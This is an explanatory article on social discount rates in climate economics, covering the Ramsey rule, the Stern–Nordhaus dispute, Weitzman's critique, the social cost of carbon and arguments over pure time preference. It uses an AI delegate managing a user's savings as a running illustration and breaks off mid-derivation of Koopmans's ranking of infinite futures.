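# Social discount rates in climate economics and the choice of an AI delegate's patience

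## What a discount rate is and where patience enters it

A discount rate is the yearly rate, after inflation, at which a future benefit loses weight in a decision made today. Governments use one to compare the cost of a railway or flood wall with benefits that arrive over decades. Climate economists use one to work out how much it is worth paying now to prevent damage in the next century. They have argued for about twenty years over how high it should be, because most of the damage is so far off that a small change in the rate can reverse their advice.

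The same question comes up whenever one party looks after another's money. A delegate is a human or AI agent that makes a decision on behalf of a person or body, called the principal. AI delegates are already on sale. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for users, depending on which accounts they connect.

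Suppose a user leaves £1,000 with an agent of this kind. The agent can spend the money today on something she wants, or put it in an account that will hold £1,030 in a year, in today's prices. If the agent discounts at 1%, next year's £1,030 is worth £1,020 today, so it saves. If it discounts at 5%, with the same user and the same account, the £1,030 is worth £981 today, so it spends.

### Present value

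The figures of £1,020 and £981 are present values. The present value of a future cost or benefit is what it is worth today after discounting, and the formula is short:

present value = B / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here B is the benefit, r the discount rate and t the number of years until the benefit arrives. At 3%, (1.03)¹⁰⁰ is about 19.2, so £1,000 due in 100 years is worth £1,000 divided by 19.2, or about £52, today. Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, borrows the economist William Nordhaus's description of discount rates as interest rates working in reverse. If you invested £52 today at 3%, it would grow to about £1,000 in a century.

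| Discount rate | £1,000 due in 10 years | £1,000 due in 30 years | £1,000 due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £905 | £742 | £370 |
| 3% | £744 | £412 | £52 |
| 5% | £614 | £231 | £8 |

Using a discount rate of 1% rather than 5% raises the present value of a benefit ten years away by about half, and that of a benefit a century away almost fiftyfold. A dispute over a few percentage points therefore matters little for resurfacing a road but a great deal for carbon emissions. The University of York (2026) reported that the British government recently lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, the rate in the middle row.

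Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), written for British officials who appraise public spending, tells them to remove general inflation from the figures before discounting. Adding the inflation rate to the discount rate gives a wrong result.

A discount factor is the number a future benefit is multiplied by to get its present value. At 3% a year, the factor for a benefit a century away is 0.052. Designers of reinforcement learning systems use a discount factor for each time step, written γ.

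### Deriving the Ramsey rule

The present value formula works for any r, so choosing r requires a separate argument. Welfare economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 studied how much of its income a nation should save. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the British Treasury commissioned, derives the rule from a sum of utilities. Utility is the wellbeing people get from their consumption, c, which in principle includes clean air and safety as well as purchases. With time in whole years, the derivation is as follows.

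Total welfare, W, adds up the utility of every year, and each year of delay shrinks utility by the rate δ:

W = U(c₀) + U(c₁)/(1 + δ) + U(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Now take a small project that costs p today and pays b in year t. An extra pound today adds U′(c₀) to utility, which economists call the marginal utility of consumption, so the project costs p × U′(c₀) in welfare. In year t it brings back b × U′(cₜ), which δ has shrunk in the meantime. The project exactly breaks even when the loss equals the gain:

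p × U′(c₀) = b × U′(cₜ) / (1 + δ)ᵗ

To go further, one has to know how fast an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. The standard assumption is that marginal utility equals c to the power of −μ. With μ at 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much from the extra pound; with μ at 2, a quarter as much. If consumption per person grows at the rate g, then consumption in year t is (1 + g)ᵗ times today's, and the break-even condition turns into

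p / b = 1 / [(1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ]ᵗ

In the present value formula, the most that anyone should pay today for a benefit b in year t is b / (1 + r)ᵗ. So the expression in square brackets must be 1 + r. For rates of a few per cent it is very nearly 1 + δ + μg, and that leaves

r = δ + μg

With δ at 1%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, the exact figure is 3.02% and the rule gives 3%. The difference disappears if time is treated as continuous instead of divided into yearly steps.

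The derivation assumes that the project is small relative to the economy, that growth is steady and known in advance, and that utility in one year does not depend on what happened in another. The standard model also treats everyone alive at a given date as equally well off, a simplification that the philosopher Greaves calls "far from innocuous" in the survey *Discounting for climate change*. This is a problem for climate policy because much of the benefit goes to people in poor countries. One of the academics whom Freeman and Groom consulted held, in their paraphrase, that "You can believe in the Ramsey Framework without believing in the Ramsey Rule". Economists still use the rule to discuss their differences, because those who disagree about the discount rate can usually say which of the rule's terms they disagree about.

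### What δ, μ and g each do

Patience enters through δ, the rate of pure time preference, at which welfare is discounted solely because it comes later. HM Treasury describes it as society's "impatience". Suppose two people have the same standard of living and the same illness, but one is alive today and the other will be alive in a hundred years. If δ is zero, curing either counts the same. If δ is 0.5%, the later cure counts for about 61% as much as the earlier one, and if δ is 1%, about 37%.

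Some writers also include in δ the chance that nobody will be there to enjoy the benefit. The economist Cameron Hepburn, writing in Resources, gives the risk of dying beforehand as one reason to discount future wellbeing. HM Treasury puts the risk of catastrophe in a separate term, L. The difference matters when comparing published figures, because someone who allows for a small yearly risk of extinction may care just as much about those who survive.

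The elasticity of marginal utility, μ, measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. It enters the discount rate multiplied by g, the growth rate of consumption per person, so it has no effect if consumption isn't growing. Economists call the product μg the wealth effect. Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year for a century. People at the end consume about seven times as much as people at the start, and if μ is 1, an extra pound does them about a seventh as much good. A planner who cared equally about both groups would still take a pound from people at the start only if it gave people at the end more than a pound.

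The discount rate can be well above zero even when δ is zero. Greaves cites the French government's Lebègue report of 2005, which set δ at 0, μ at 2 and g at 2%, giving a rate of 4%. If people expect to become poorer, g is negative, and with δ at zero the rate is negative too, so a pound is worth more in the poorer future than it is today.

The wealth effect applies to benefits measured in money, but it may not apply to benefits measured in other units. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury discounted money at 3.5% and health at 1.5%. It left the wealth effect, μg, out of the health rate on the grounds that an added year of life is worth no less to someone with a higher income.

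Of the three terms, g is the most clearly factual, though it concerns the future and forecasters get it wrong. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5% a year for Britain, where the older guidance had 2%. μ is only partly factual. Economists can estimate how much less a pound is worth to richer people, and Freeman and Groom put the likely range of μ for Britain at 1 to 1.5. But μ also determines how much a planner will take from a rich generation to help a poor one, and a view about inequality is hard to infer from consumption data. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on δ, and there is a prior question of whether that evidence should concern how people do treat the future or how they ought to.

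μg is easily mistaken for impatience. A medical student who expects to earn three times as much in ten years has a sound reason to borrow and spend now, even if she cares about her later self as much as her present one. A delegate that saw only her borrowing might attribute it to a high δ, and would then keep spending her money freely after her salary had stopped rising.

### Impatience, social weighting and market interest

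A person's own impatience concerns only her own life. Someone who prefers a holiday this summer to a slightly better one next summer gives up some of her own later pleasure for earlier pleasure. An agent managing £1,000 of her money has good reason to consider her impatience, even if it shouldn't always defer to it.

Discounting future generations differs from discounting one's own future, because the people who gain from a high δ are not the people who lose. A government that discounts welfare in the twenty-second century acts for current voters, most of whom will be dead by then, and disadvantages people who have no say. Yet the usual derivation of the Ramsey rule uses one δ for both purposes. The New Zealand Treasury (2024) objects that a person may discount her own consumption in old age, but that this gives no ethical basis for discounting future generations in the same way. Measuring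 how impatient citizens are in their own affairs, however accurately, therefore cannot settle the social δ without the further premise that governments ought to copy that impatience.

A market interest rate differs from both of these because it is a price, which moves with anything that affects the supply of savings or the demand for loans. In June 2026 the Bank of England's figures for index-linked government bonds, which protect the lender against inflation, gave a real yield of 1.7% over ten years and 2.2% over twenty. Such yields were below zero for long stretches of the 2010s and early 2020s, but that does not show that the British had come to care more about the future than the present. Freeman and Groom attribute the negative yields largely to the Bank's own bond purchases and to rules that pushed pension funds into the same market.

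Greaves describes an ideal economy in which these quantities would be equal. If society saved exactly as much as it should, the return on one more unit of investment would equal the Ramsey rate. If investors bore all the costs and received all the benefits of what they financed, the interest rate on loans would equal that return. She calls the last assumption "wildly implausible", since side effects such as pollution are everywhere.

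When the rates differ, each is used to compare a project with a different use of the money. Suppose the Ramsey rate is 2%, other investments return 5% to society, and a proposed flood wall returns 3%. Building the wall is better than consuming the money today, because 3% is more than 2%, but putting the money into the other investments is better still. The wall therefore passes at 2% and fails at 5%, and the two results don't contradict each other.

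The agent with £1,000 is in a similar position. It can look up the account's 3% return, but it can't infer from that rate how much its user minds waiting, which is harder to find out. If the agent were acting for a ministry and the money were meant for sea defences, it would need a view on how to weigh one generation against another, which neither the bank nor any single user could supply.

### Two ways to choose the numbers, and two kinds of public rate

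Economists who take the prescriptive approach choose δ and μ by ethical argument and accept whatever discount rate follows. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, is the usual example.

Those who take the descriptive approach, such as Nordhaus, choose δ and μ so that the model reproduces the saving and returns observed in real markets. Kelleher traces both labels to a chapter in the second assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, but thinks they are imperfect because descriptivists also end up recommending policies.

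Governments have a similar choice about what their official rate should represent. Under the social time preference approach, a government bases the rate on a view of social welfare, usually through the Ramsey rule. The rate then measures how much future consumption would make up for a given loss of consumption today.

Under the social opportunity cost approach, the government bases the discount rate on what the money could earn in markets. HM Treasury describes this as the return the funds would be expected to earn in the private sector if the state had not taxed or borrowed them. A public project then has to do at least as well as the private investment it displaces.

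The two pairs of terms overlap but are not equivalent. A treasury that adopts social time preference and uses the Ramsey rule still has to decide whether its δ should reflect citizens' actual preferences or a judgement about what is good for them.

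## How Stern and Nordhaus reached opposite climate policies

The Stern Review, which the British government published in October 2006, concluded that governments should cut emissions sharply and soon because the damage prevented would far exceed the cost. William Nordhaus, who had spent years building DICE, a computer model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, published a reply in 2007. He thought governments should begin with modest cuts and tighten them over time. Both Stern and Nordhaus accepted that warming was harmful and that emitters should pay for the harm.

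### Cutting now or cutting later

*A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2007) compares Stern's targets with those of his critics. The atmosphere then held greenhouse gases equivalent to about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from 280 before industrialisation. Stern wanted to stop the rise at about 550, which meant cutting emissions by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Warming would reach about 2°C after a century and eventually level off at about 3°C. Most other economists recommended paths that took the concentration past 600 within a century and warming to about 2.5°C, with temperatures still climbing.

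The critics recommend small emissions cuts at first and larger ones later, a path economists call the climate policy ramp. The ramp follows from discounting. A planner who discounts at 5.5% a year values a $100 cost due in 50 years at about $6 today, and so has a strong reason to postpone the expensive cuts. At 1.4%, the same cost is valued at about $50, so waiting saves much less.

Nordhaus's rate was 5.5% and Stern's was 1.4%. Both come from the Ramsey rule, r = δ + μg, with different numbers in it.

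| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, μ | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight left on damage 100 years away | 25% | 0.4% |

Stern thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight because they live later. *Discounting and Climate Policy* (van der Ploeg, 2020) explains that Stern's 0.1% allows only for the remote chance that something like a meteorite ends the world as we know it. Nordhaus fitted his δ and μ to market returns. Published figures for his rate vary a little, and *Social Discounting and the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Peres, 2024) gives 5.4% for the 2008 version of the model.

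The last row of the table treats time as continuous, so that the weight on damage t years away is e^(−rt). For a century, Stern's weight is e^(−1.4), or 0.247, and Nordhaus's is e^(−5.5), or 0.0041. If warming destroys $1 trillion of output in a hundred years, Stern would pay up to $247 billion today to prevent it and Nordhaus about $4 billion. The ratio is e^(4.1), or about 60. (Discounting in yearly steps brings it down to about 53.)

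### Where the gap comes from

The two rates are 4.1 percentage points apart. To see how much each parameter contributes, start from Stern's 1.4% and change one number at a time:

- Raising δ from 0.1% to 1.5% adds 1.4 points.
- Raising g from 1.3% to 2%, with μ still at 1, adds 0.7 points.
- Raising μ from 1 to 2, with growth now at 2%, adds 2.0 points.

Over a century, the change in δ cuts the weight on future damage by a factor of about 4, the change in g by a factor of 2, and the change in μ by a factor of more than 7. Multiplying these gives the overall factor of 60.

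By this count, μ moves the rate more than δ does, although δ gets most of the attention. The count depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because the Ramsey rule multiplies μ by g. If μ rises first, while growth is still 1.3%, it adds only 1.3 points, and growth then adds 1.4. Averaging the two orders gives about 1.65 points for μ and 1.05 for g, so μ still contributes slightly more than δ, which adds 1.4 in either order.

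Someone can therefore share Stern's view of future generations and still reject his policy. Weitzman gives an example he considers reasonable, with a δ of zero, a μ of 3 and growth of 2%. These values produce a discount rate of 6%, higher than Nordhaus's. A planner who uses them cares as much about people in 2106 as about people today, but expects people in 2106 to be about seven times richer and sees little value in making them richer still.

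The choice of μ is partly ethical too, and Weitzman thought Stern was inconsistent about it. Stern stressed that warming would hurt the world's poorest people most. A high μ strengthens that argument because it gives much more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person than to one lost by a rich person. But Stern set μ at 1 in his modelling, the bottom of the range most economists would accept, which favours a transfer from people alive today to descendants who may be ten times better off.

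The two transfers run in different directions. The standard model leaves out inequality among people alive at the same date, so it can represent only the transfer across time. In that model, a high μ counts against cutting emissions, even if the planner chose it out of concern for the poor.

Weitzman also worked out what Stern's values would imply for ordinary saving. A family that plans across generations, earns a constant return r and lives on what its wealth yields should save a share (r − δ)/(μr) of that income. If δ is close to zero and μ is 1, the share is close to 100% whatever the return, and no family saves that much. With δ at 2%, μ at 2 and a return of 6%, the share is a third. Stern could answer that a household's saving is poor evidence of how much weight its great-grandchildren deserve. Weitzman conceded that there might be something in this, but still thought it a weak basis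 for such expensive advice.

### Stern's discounting in Nordhaus's model

Stern and Nordhaus used different models, so comparing their conclusions can't show how much of the difference comes from discounting. Nordhaus therefore ran DICE with Stern's discounting, leaving the climate science and damage estimates unchanged.

With Nordhaus's own parameters, the best policy was a carbon price of about $35 per ton of carbon in 2015 and a 14% cut in emissions. With Stern's δ and μ, the price rose to about $360 and the cut to 53%. The prices are about $10 and $98 per ton of carbon dioxide, the more common unit today. Changing the discounting alone therefore brought Nordhaus's gradual policy close to Stern's.

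The carbon price rose about tenfold, not sixtyfold, because a ton of carbon does harm in every year after its release. The factor of 60 applies only to harm a century away, and Stern and Nordhaus weigh harm over the next two or three decades fairly similarly.

Nordhaus then kept δ near zero but raised μ until the model again produced realistic returns on capital, and the carbon price fell almost to where it had started. This result makes it hard to attribute Stern's recommendations to δ alone, and Nordhaus's own summaries changed accordingly. His draft, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), traced the recommendations to a near-zero discount rate. The published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), traced them to a near-zero rate of time preference "combined with a specific utility function", which includes μ.

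### Damage estimates and catastrophe

Some of Stern's critics saw problems beyond his discount rate. The economists Tol and Yohe (2006) blamed the very low rate, but they also said Stern had counted some risks twice and had assumed that people would stay as vulnerable to the climate as they are now for two centuries or more. On that assumption, farmers in 2200 would be no better protected against drought than farmers today, however rich they had become. Tol and Yohe attributed the double counting and the fixed vulnerability to substandard analysis, but accepted that the low rate was open to debate.

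Weitzman agreed that Stern's estimates leaned towards action. Most studies put the damage from unchecked warming at between 0% and 3% of output a century from now, and Stern in effect used 5%. Stern also put the cost of his policy at about 1% of output a year, but Weitzman thought it would be at least twice that.

A simple calculation of Weitzman's shows how much these figures matter next to the discount rate. Suppose the world gives up 1% of its output now to prevent a loss of 5% of output in a century. Output will have grown in the meantime, so the loss is larger in money terms, and the benefit for each dollar of cost is

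5 × e^(−100(r − g)), where r − g = δ + (μ − 1)g

Stern sets μ to 1, which removes the growth term. His r − g therefore equals his δ of 0.1%, and each dollar spent returns about $4.50, however fast the economy grows. With Nordhaus's parameters, r − g is 3.5% and each dollar returns about 15 cents.

With less favourable estimates than Stern's, say damage of 3% of world output and a cost of 2%, the policy still passes at Stern's rate, returning about $1.36 on the dollar. At Nordhaus's rate it fails even with Stern's own estimates, and the damage would have to reach about 33% of output before a 1% sacrifice broke even. So within the usual range of estimates, the discount rate generally decides the result, though a policy that costs 2% of output to prevent a 1% loss fails at either rate.

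Members of Stern's team objected to being judged on sums of this kind. In *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007), they argued that the case for action rested first on detailed evidence about temperatures, water, sea levels and extreme weather around the world. They called models that add up the whole world economy over centuries "grossly simplistic". Acting quickly also mattered because temperatures respond slowly to emissions. At the rate of emissions in 2007, the atmosphere would pass 550 parts per million in about half a century, after which holding warming to 3°C would be practically impossible.

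This is a fair defence of Stern's concern about warming, but a weaker defence of his target. To choose between stopping at 550 parts per million and stopping at 650, a government has to compare costs with benefits at different dates, not just know that floods and droughts will get worse. Weitzman complained that Stern used an economic model without committing himself to it or to any other framework in which people could check his recommendations.

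Yet Weitzman thought the Review contained a better argument than the one in its model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had just projected average warming of 2.8°C over the following century, with a spread that he took to imply about a 3% chance of more than 6°C. The earth has not been that hot for tens of millions of years, and nobody has data on how an economy would fare. Stern had mentioned losses of 20% to 35% of output from catastrophes after 2105. Losses that large approach the 33% loss a century away at which action would be justified even with Nordhaus's discounting, but they would come later, so the threshold for them would be higher.

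Economists usually model future growth as a bell curve and assume that they know its average and spread, which makes disasters so improbable that they hardly affect the expected value of an extra dollar. Weitzman argued that if economists have to estimate the average and spread from limited experience, the right curve is Student's t-distribution, which has thicker tails. An extra dollar is worth vastly more to people who have almost nothing, and in the thicker tail the probability of ruin does not shrink fast enough to offset this. The expected marginal utility of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite.

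An infinite value would justify any sacrifice, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. Peres notes that including such catastrophes may make cost-benefit analysis break down. Weitzman concluded, more modestly, that governments should think of emission cuts mainly as insurance against ruin and only secondarily as a way of moving consumption from one date to another. This supports some of Stern's urgency without requiring his values for δ and μ.

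### Weitzman's verdict

Weitzman did not think Nordhaus's side could be confident of its rate either. If the right rate is equally likely to be 6% or 1.4%, the effective rate over a century is about 2%, well below the midpoint of 3.7%, because the planner should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

The discount rate also depends on how risky the benefits are. Shares had historically returned about 7% a year and American Treasury bills about 1%. If the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the economy, as most climate models assume, they resemble shares and should be discounted at the higher rate. But much of the damage would be to farming, coasts and wildlife, which depend little on progress in computing or medicine. If the benefits are halfway between the two cases, Weitzman's formula gives a rate of about 1.7% over a century, which is close to Stern's.

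He also tried calibrating δ and μ to both market returns at once. This gave a δ of 151% a year and a μ of about 150, which nobody would use for policy. Nordhaus could match the return on capital with plausible parameters, but the same parameters could not explain the low return on safe assets.

Weitzman favored a discount rate of perhaps 2% to 4% and a policy between Stern's and Nordhaus's. He wanted governments to tighten emissions policy gradually while funding serious research into early signs of catastrophe and into emergency measures, and to consider all-out cuts in ten or twenty years if the evidence justified them. He accepted that early detection might prove impossible, and thought that in that case governments should cut emissions drastically without waiting. He found Stern's formal economics unconvincing, but left open whether Stern would prove right and, if so, for the right reasons.

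### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials can use it to judge whether a rule that reduces emissions is worth its cost, and many economists recommend setting a carbon tax equal to it. The effect of changing the discount rate is easy to see in this single figure.

van der Ploeg derives a short formula for it. He takes world output of $80 trillion and assumes that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet slightly and permanently. On his estimates, it destroys about 37 cents' worth of output in the first year. The yearly loss then grows with the economy at the rate g, while discounting shrinks it at the rate r. Adding up all future years gives

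social cost of carbon = first year's damage / (r − g) = $0.37 / (δ + (μ − 1)g)

His base case sets δ at zero, μ at 2 and growth at 2%, so he divides the 37 cents by 0.02 and gets $18.50. He then changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameters | Discount rate | Social cost per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: δ = 0, μ = 2, g = 2% | 4% | $18.50 |
| δ raised to 1.5% | 5.5% | $10.60 |
| μ lowered to 1.5 | 3% | $37.00 |
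| g lowered to 1.5% | 3% | $24.70 |

The last two rows have the same discount rate but different results. Slower growth lowers the rate, which makes future damage count for more, but it also leaves less output for warming to destroy.

The second row uses Nordhaus's parameters. With Stern's, the denominator is 0.1% and the social cost is about $370, or 35 times as much. Half of the $370 represents damage more than 690 years away, whereas half of Nordhaus's $10.60 represents damage within 20 years. If δ were zero and μ were 1, the sum would be infinite. Few people would trust a forecast of damage in the year 2700, so the $370 is better evidence of the formula's sensitivity than of the actual cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide.

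Official American estimates have used a narrower range of rates but still vary a great deal. At the start of Joe Biden's presidency the federal figure was $51 a tonne, at a rate of 3%. Peres reports that the economists Carleton and Greenstone proposed using 2% because interest rates had been low for a decade. That would raise the figure to $125. Rennert and colleagues later estimated $185, also at 2%, but with updated climate and damage models. Lowering the rate by one point added $74, and the newer models accounted for most of the remaining $60.

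In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The federal government has since withdrawn these estimates. Under them, a regulation that cut emissions for $150 a tonne would have been worth its cost at 2%, but not at 2.5%.

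## The case for counting future welfare equally

A change of half a percentage point in the discount rate can decide whether a climate regulation goes ahead, and the choice of δ alone can change the rate by that much. Stern used 0.1%, the British Treasury uses 0.5% and Nordhaus used 1.5%. Stern's figure rests on an argument, much older than climate economics, that δ should be zero.

### The argument from impartiality

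The argument has three premises:

- When a government compares policies, equal amounts of welfare count equally unless some morally relevant difference separates the people who receive them.
- The date at which a person lives is not a morally relevant difference.
- A positive δ gives welfare less weight solely because it comes later.

It follows that a government should set δ at zero.

By definition, a positive δ gives later welfare less weight. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes it as a hurdle that policies for later people have to clear. With δ at 1.5% a year, giving up one unit of wellbeing today is justified only if it produces about 4.4 units a century from now.

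The argument's main moral premise is that the date of a person's welfare does not affect its value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that the time at which a person lives cannot affect the value of his happiness "from a universal point of view". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination, though later in the same paper he also analyzed the case of a positive rate. Arthur Pigou blamed it on a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

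These are verdicts more than arguments, and Greaves puts "argument" in quotation marks when she presents the case from impartiality. That case is appealing because it is hard to say why curing a headache should be worth more in one year than in another if the sufferer and her circumstances are the same.

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981), the philosopher Derek Parfit criticized economists who apply a positive rate to public projects with immediate costs and distant benefits. He also tried to explain why discounting nevertheless seems natural. *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo, 2021) cites his later work for the point that reasons for discounting may concern things that only tend to accompany the passage of time. For instance, future people will probably be richer, and forecasts about them are less reliable. An economist can account for each of these directly,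 as the Ramsey rule does for wealth through μg, and δ then represents only the date.

Greaves gives two further arguments for setting δ to zero. In the first, Sarah could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and the choice would affect nobody else. A planner with δ at 1% would still rank the later life as worse, because it gets only 37% of the weight of the earlier one.

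The other argument concerns the past. If δ applies in both directions, then at 1% a death in 1926 was 2.7 times as bad as a death in 2026, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, planners at different dates disagree. A government in 2030 with a δ of 1% would refuse to sacrifice 100 units of its citizens' welfare to provide 150 units in 2130, because it values the 150 at about 55. Its successor in 2130, which gives past welfare full weight, would wish the 2030 government had made the sacrifice, even with no new information. Greaves considers this a fairly mild fault because the planner foresees regret but never tries to reverse her own decision.

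Robert Solow argued in 1974 that people acting together, "in solemn conclave assembled", should use a zero rate. Broome, in *Discounting the Future*, likewise considers only plans that governments make for the public. This matters because the most common reply to impartiality is that almost everyone is impatient. Solow could accept that individuals are impatient and still deny that a government may impose the same impatience on other people.

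Many of the people whose future welfare would be discounted are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) illustrates this with a δ of 3% and a gap of 25 years between generations. At that rate, a government values the lifetime welfare of people over fifty twice as highly as their children's and four times as highly as their grandchildren's. A voter who accepts discounting the welfare of people in the twenty-third century might be less comfortable discounting her own family's.

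However, Eden (2023) finds that, under standard assumptions, caring more about future generations means caring less about the elderly. Suppose people discount their own later years at 1% a year and the planner respects this. A year at 75 then has about 61% of the weight of a year at 25. If the planner also gives every lifetime the same total weight, she will favour the young over the old today. Discounting by date of birth at 1% would cancel this effect, because the 75-year-old was born fifty years before the 25-year-old. A defender of δ = 0 can avoid the result by ignoring people's impatience even within their own lives, but Solow's distinction between public and private decisions doesn't by itself justify that.

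### The chance that nobody will be alive

Stern accepted the argument for zero and still used 0.1%, because the human race might not survive to enjoy the benefits. Suppose that the risk of extinction is a constant h each year. The probability that people are still alive after t years is then

S(t) = e^(−ht)

A planner who counts everyone's welfare equally, but doesn't know whether anyone will be there, multiplies welfare in year t by S(t). Pure time preference multiplies it by e^(−δt). The two together give e^(−(δ + h)t), so h adds to the discount rate in exactly the same way as δ. Taking logarithms gives the yearly risk that corresponds to any belief about survival over T years:

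h = −ln S(T) / T

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested in 2003 that humanity had about an even chance of surviving the next century, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.7% (−ln(0.5)/100). Freeman and Groom compare this with Stern's figure and with the 1% that the economist David Newbery proposed in 1992.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of extinction within a century | Average time until extinction |
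|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 years |
| 0.7% | 50% | about 140 years |
| 1% | 63% | 100 years |

Adding 1% to the discount rate to account for extinction implies that humanity probably won't survive another century. Adding 0.1% implies a far lower risk, although both adjustments look small.

The risk h is an estimate that evidence can change. If astronomers ruled out a class of asteroid impacts, a planner who discounted because of extinction risk would lower her rate, but one who discounted because she cared less about later people would have no reason to. The first planner also thinks that if there are people in 2126, their welfare matters as much as anyone's.

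Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, regard discounting for extinction as a form of equal treatment. Their planner weights each generation by its probability of existing and by its size. As long as population grows faster than the risk of extinction accumulates, later generations receive more total weight than earlier ones.

Ordinary deaths do not justify a higher social discount rate. About 1% of a population may die in a year, but others are born, and a flood wall protects whoever is living behind it. Freeman and Groom make this point against economists who have used individual mortality to argue for a higher rate.

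They also leave extinction out of δ. A fixed h assumes that the risk is the same every year and that no policy affects it, so it is useless for judging a programme to deflect asteroids, whose whole benefit is to raise S(t). Most disasters would also leave survivors, who would be poorer and would therefore gain more from an extra pound. Allowing for such disasters lowers the discount rate. One of the academics they consulted thought Stern had chosen the figure of 0.1% more or less without basis.

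Mintz-Woo thinks Stern's reasoning should have led to a higher discount rate. Extinction is only one way a policy can fail to deliver its expected benefits. The people behind a flood wall may move away, or a better defence may make the wall redundant. It seems inconsistent for a planner to discount for extinction but ignore these other risks. But the other risks differ greatly between a flood wall, a vaccine and a cut in emissions, and few of them grow at a steady rate. A planner can account for them more accurately by reducing the expected benefits of each affected project than by raising the discount rate for every project.

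### How much the present would have to save

If future welfare counts equally and investment is productive, it seems that people alive today should save a great deal. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, found equal treatment reasonable but gave it up, partly because he thought it immoral to demand very high saving from any generation. He credited the objection to Tjalling Koopmans, and Partha Dasgupta later raised it against Stern.

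The size of the demand follows from the Ramsey rule. Imagine a society that lasts for ever and lives entirely on its wealth, which earns a constant return r. On the best possible plan, r = δ + μg in every year, so consumption grows at the rate

g = (r − δ)/μ

Let s be the share of its wealth that the society spends each year. Wealth earns r and loses s, so it grows at r − s. If s is constant, consumption grows at the same rate as wealth, which means that r − s = (r − δ)/μ. Solving for s gives

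s = (δ + (μ − 1)r)/μ

When μ is 1, s equals δ whatever the return. A society with Stern's δ of 0.1% would therefore spend 0.1% of its wealth each year. If the return is 4%, its income is 4% of its wealth, so it would spend 2.5% of its income and save the other 97.5%. Weitzman's formula for saving gives the same result. If δ were zero, the society would never spend anything.

With this saving, consumption would grow at 3.9% a year and be about 49 times higher after a century, so the first generation would live on a fortieth of its income for the sake of people far better off. Greaves contrasts this with the familiar complaint that utilitarianism requires the rich to give most of their money to the poor. A rich person who refuses may simply be selfish, but it is much harder to see why the poor should make large sacrifices for the rich.

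The result depends heavily on μ, however. With μ at 1, a planner accepts a 1% cut in the consumption of a poor generation in exchange for a 1% rise in that of an equally large rich one. Raising μ makes her less willing to do so:

| μ, with δ at 0.1% and a return of 4% | Share of wealth spent each year | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 97.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.40% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 2.05% | 48.8% |
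| 3 | 2.70% | 32.5% |

Greaves reports that Arrow calculated a saving rate of over two thirds under conditions that seem plausible. The formula gives exactly two thirds when δ is zero and μ is 1.5. She also lists Dasgupta among the economists who responded to such figures by raising μ instead of δ.

A modest δ does little to lower the implied saving rate. With μ at 1, a δ of 0.5% still implies saving 87.5% of income, and even Nordhaus's 1.5% implies 62.5%. To bring saving down to 32.5% without changing μ, a planner would need a δ of 2.7%, which is higher than most people on either side of the climate debate would accept. If these saving rates are unacceptable, the problem is more likely to be the value of μ.

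Defending δ = 0 with a high μ, however, brings back a high discount rate, as in Weitzman's example. Stern's case for rapid cuts in emissions then has to rest on something else, such as the risk of catastrophe. A planner who wants to keep μ at 1 needs another answer to the objection.

One possible reply is to question the imaginary society, which has no wages and earns a 4% return however much it invests. In a real economy, technical progress raises incomes even if nobody saves more, and Greaves notes that assuming more progress tends to reduce the best rate of saving. Returns also tend to fall as capital accumulates, since the tenth railway between two cities is worth less than the first. Both effects bring the best rate of saving down from 97.5%, but how far depends on forecasts of technology and returns over centuries.

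### Ranking futures that never end

Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965 found a different difficulty that arises when the future is endless. The undiscounted total is infinite whether every generation has a welfare of 1 or 2, so comparing totals cannot show that the future with a welfare of 2 is better.

Koopmans started from conditions that a sensible ranking of futures might meet, which Freeman and Groom set out as a sequence. More consumption should be better than less. A small change in consumption should not make a future jump in the ranking, a condition known as continuity. Each period should contribute to the total independently of the others, which makes welfare a weighted sum:

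W = D₀U(c₀) + D₁U(c₁) + D₂U(c₂) + …

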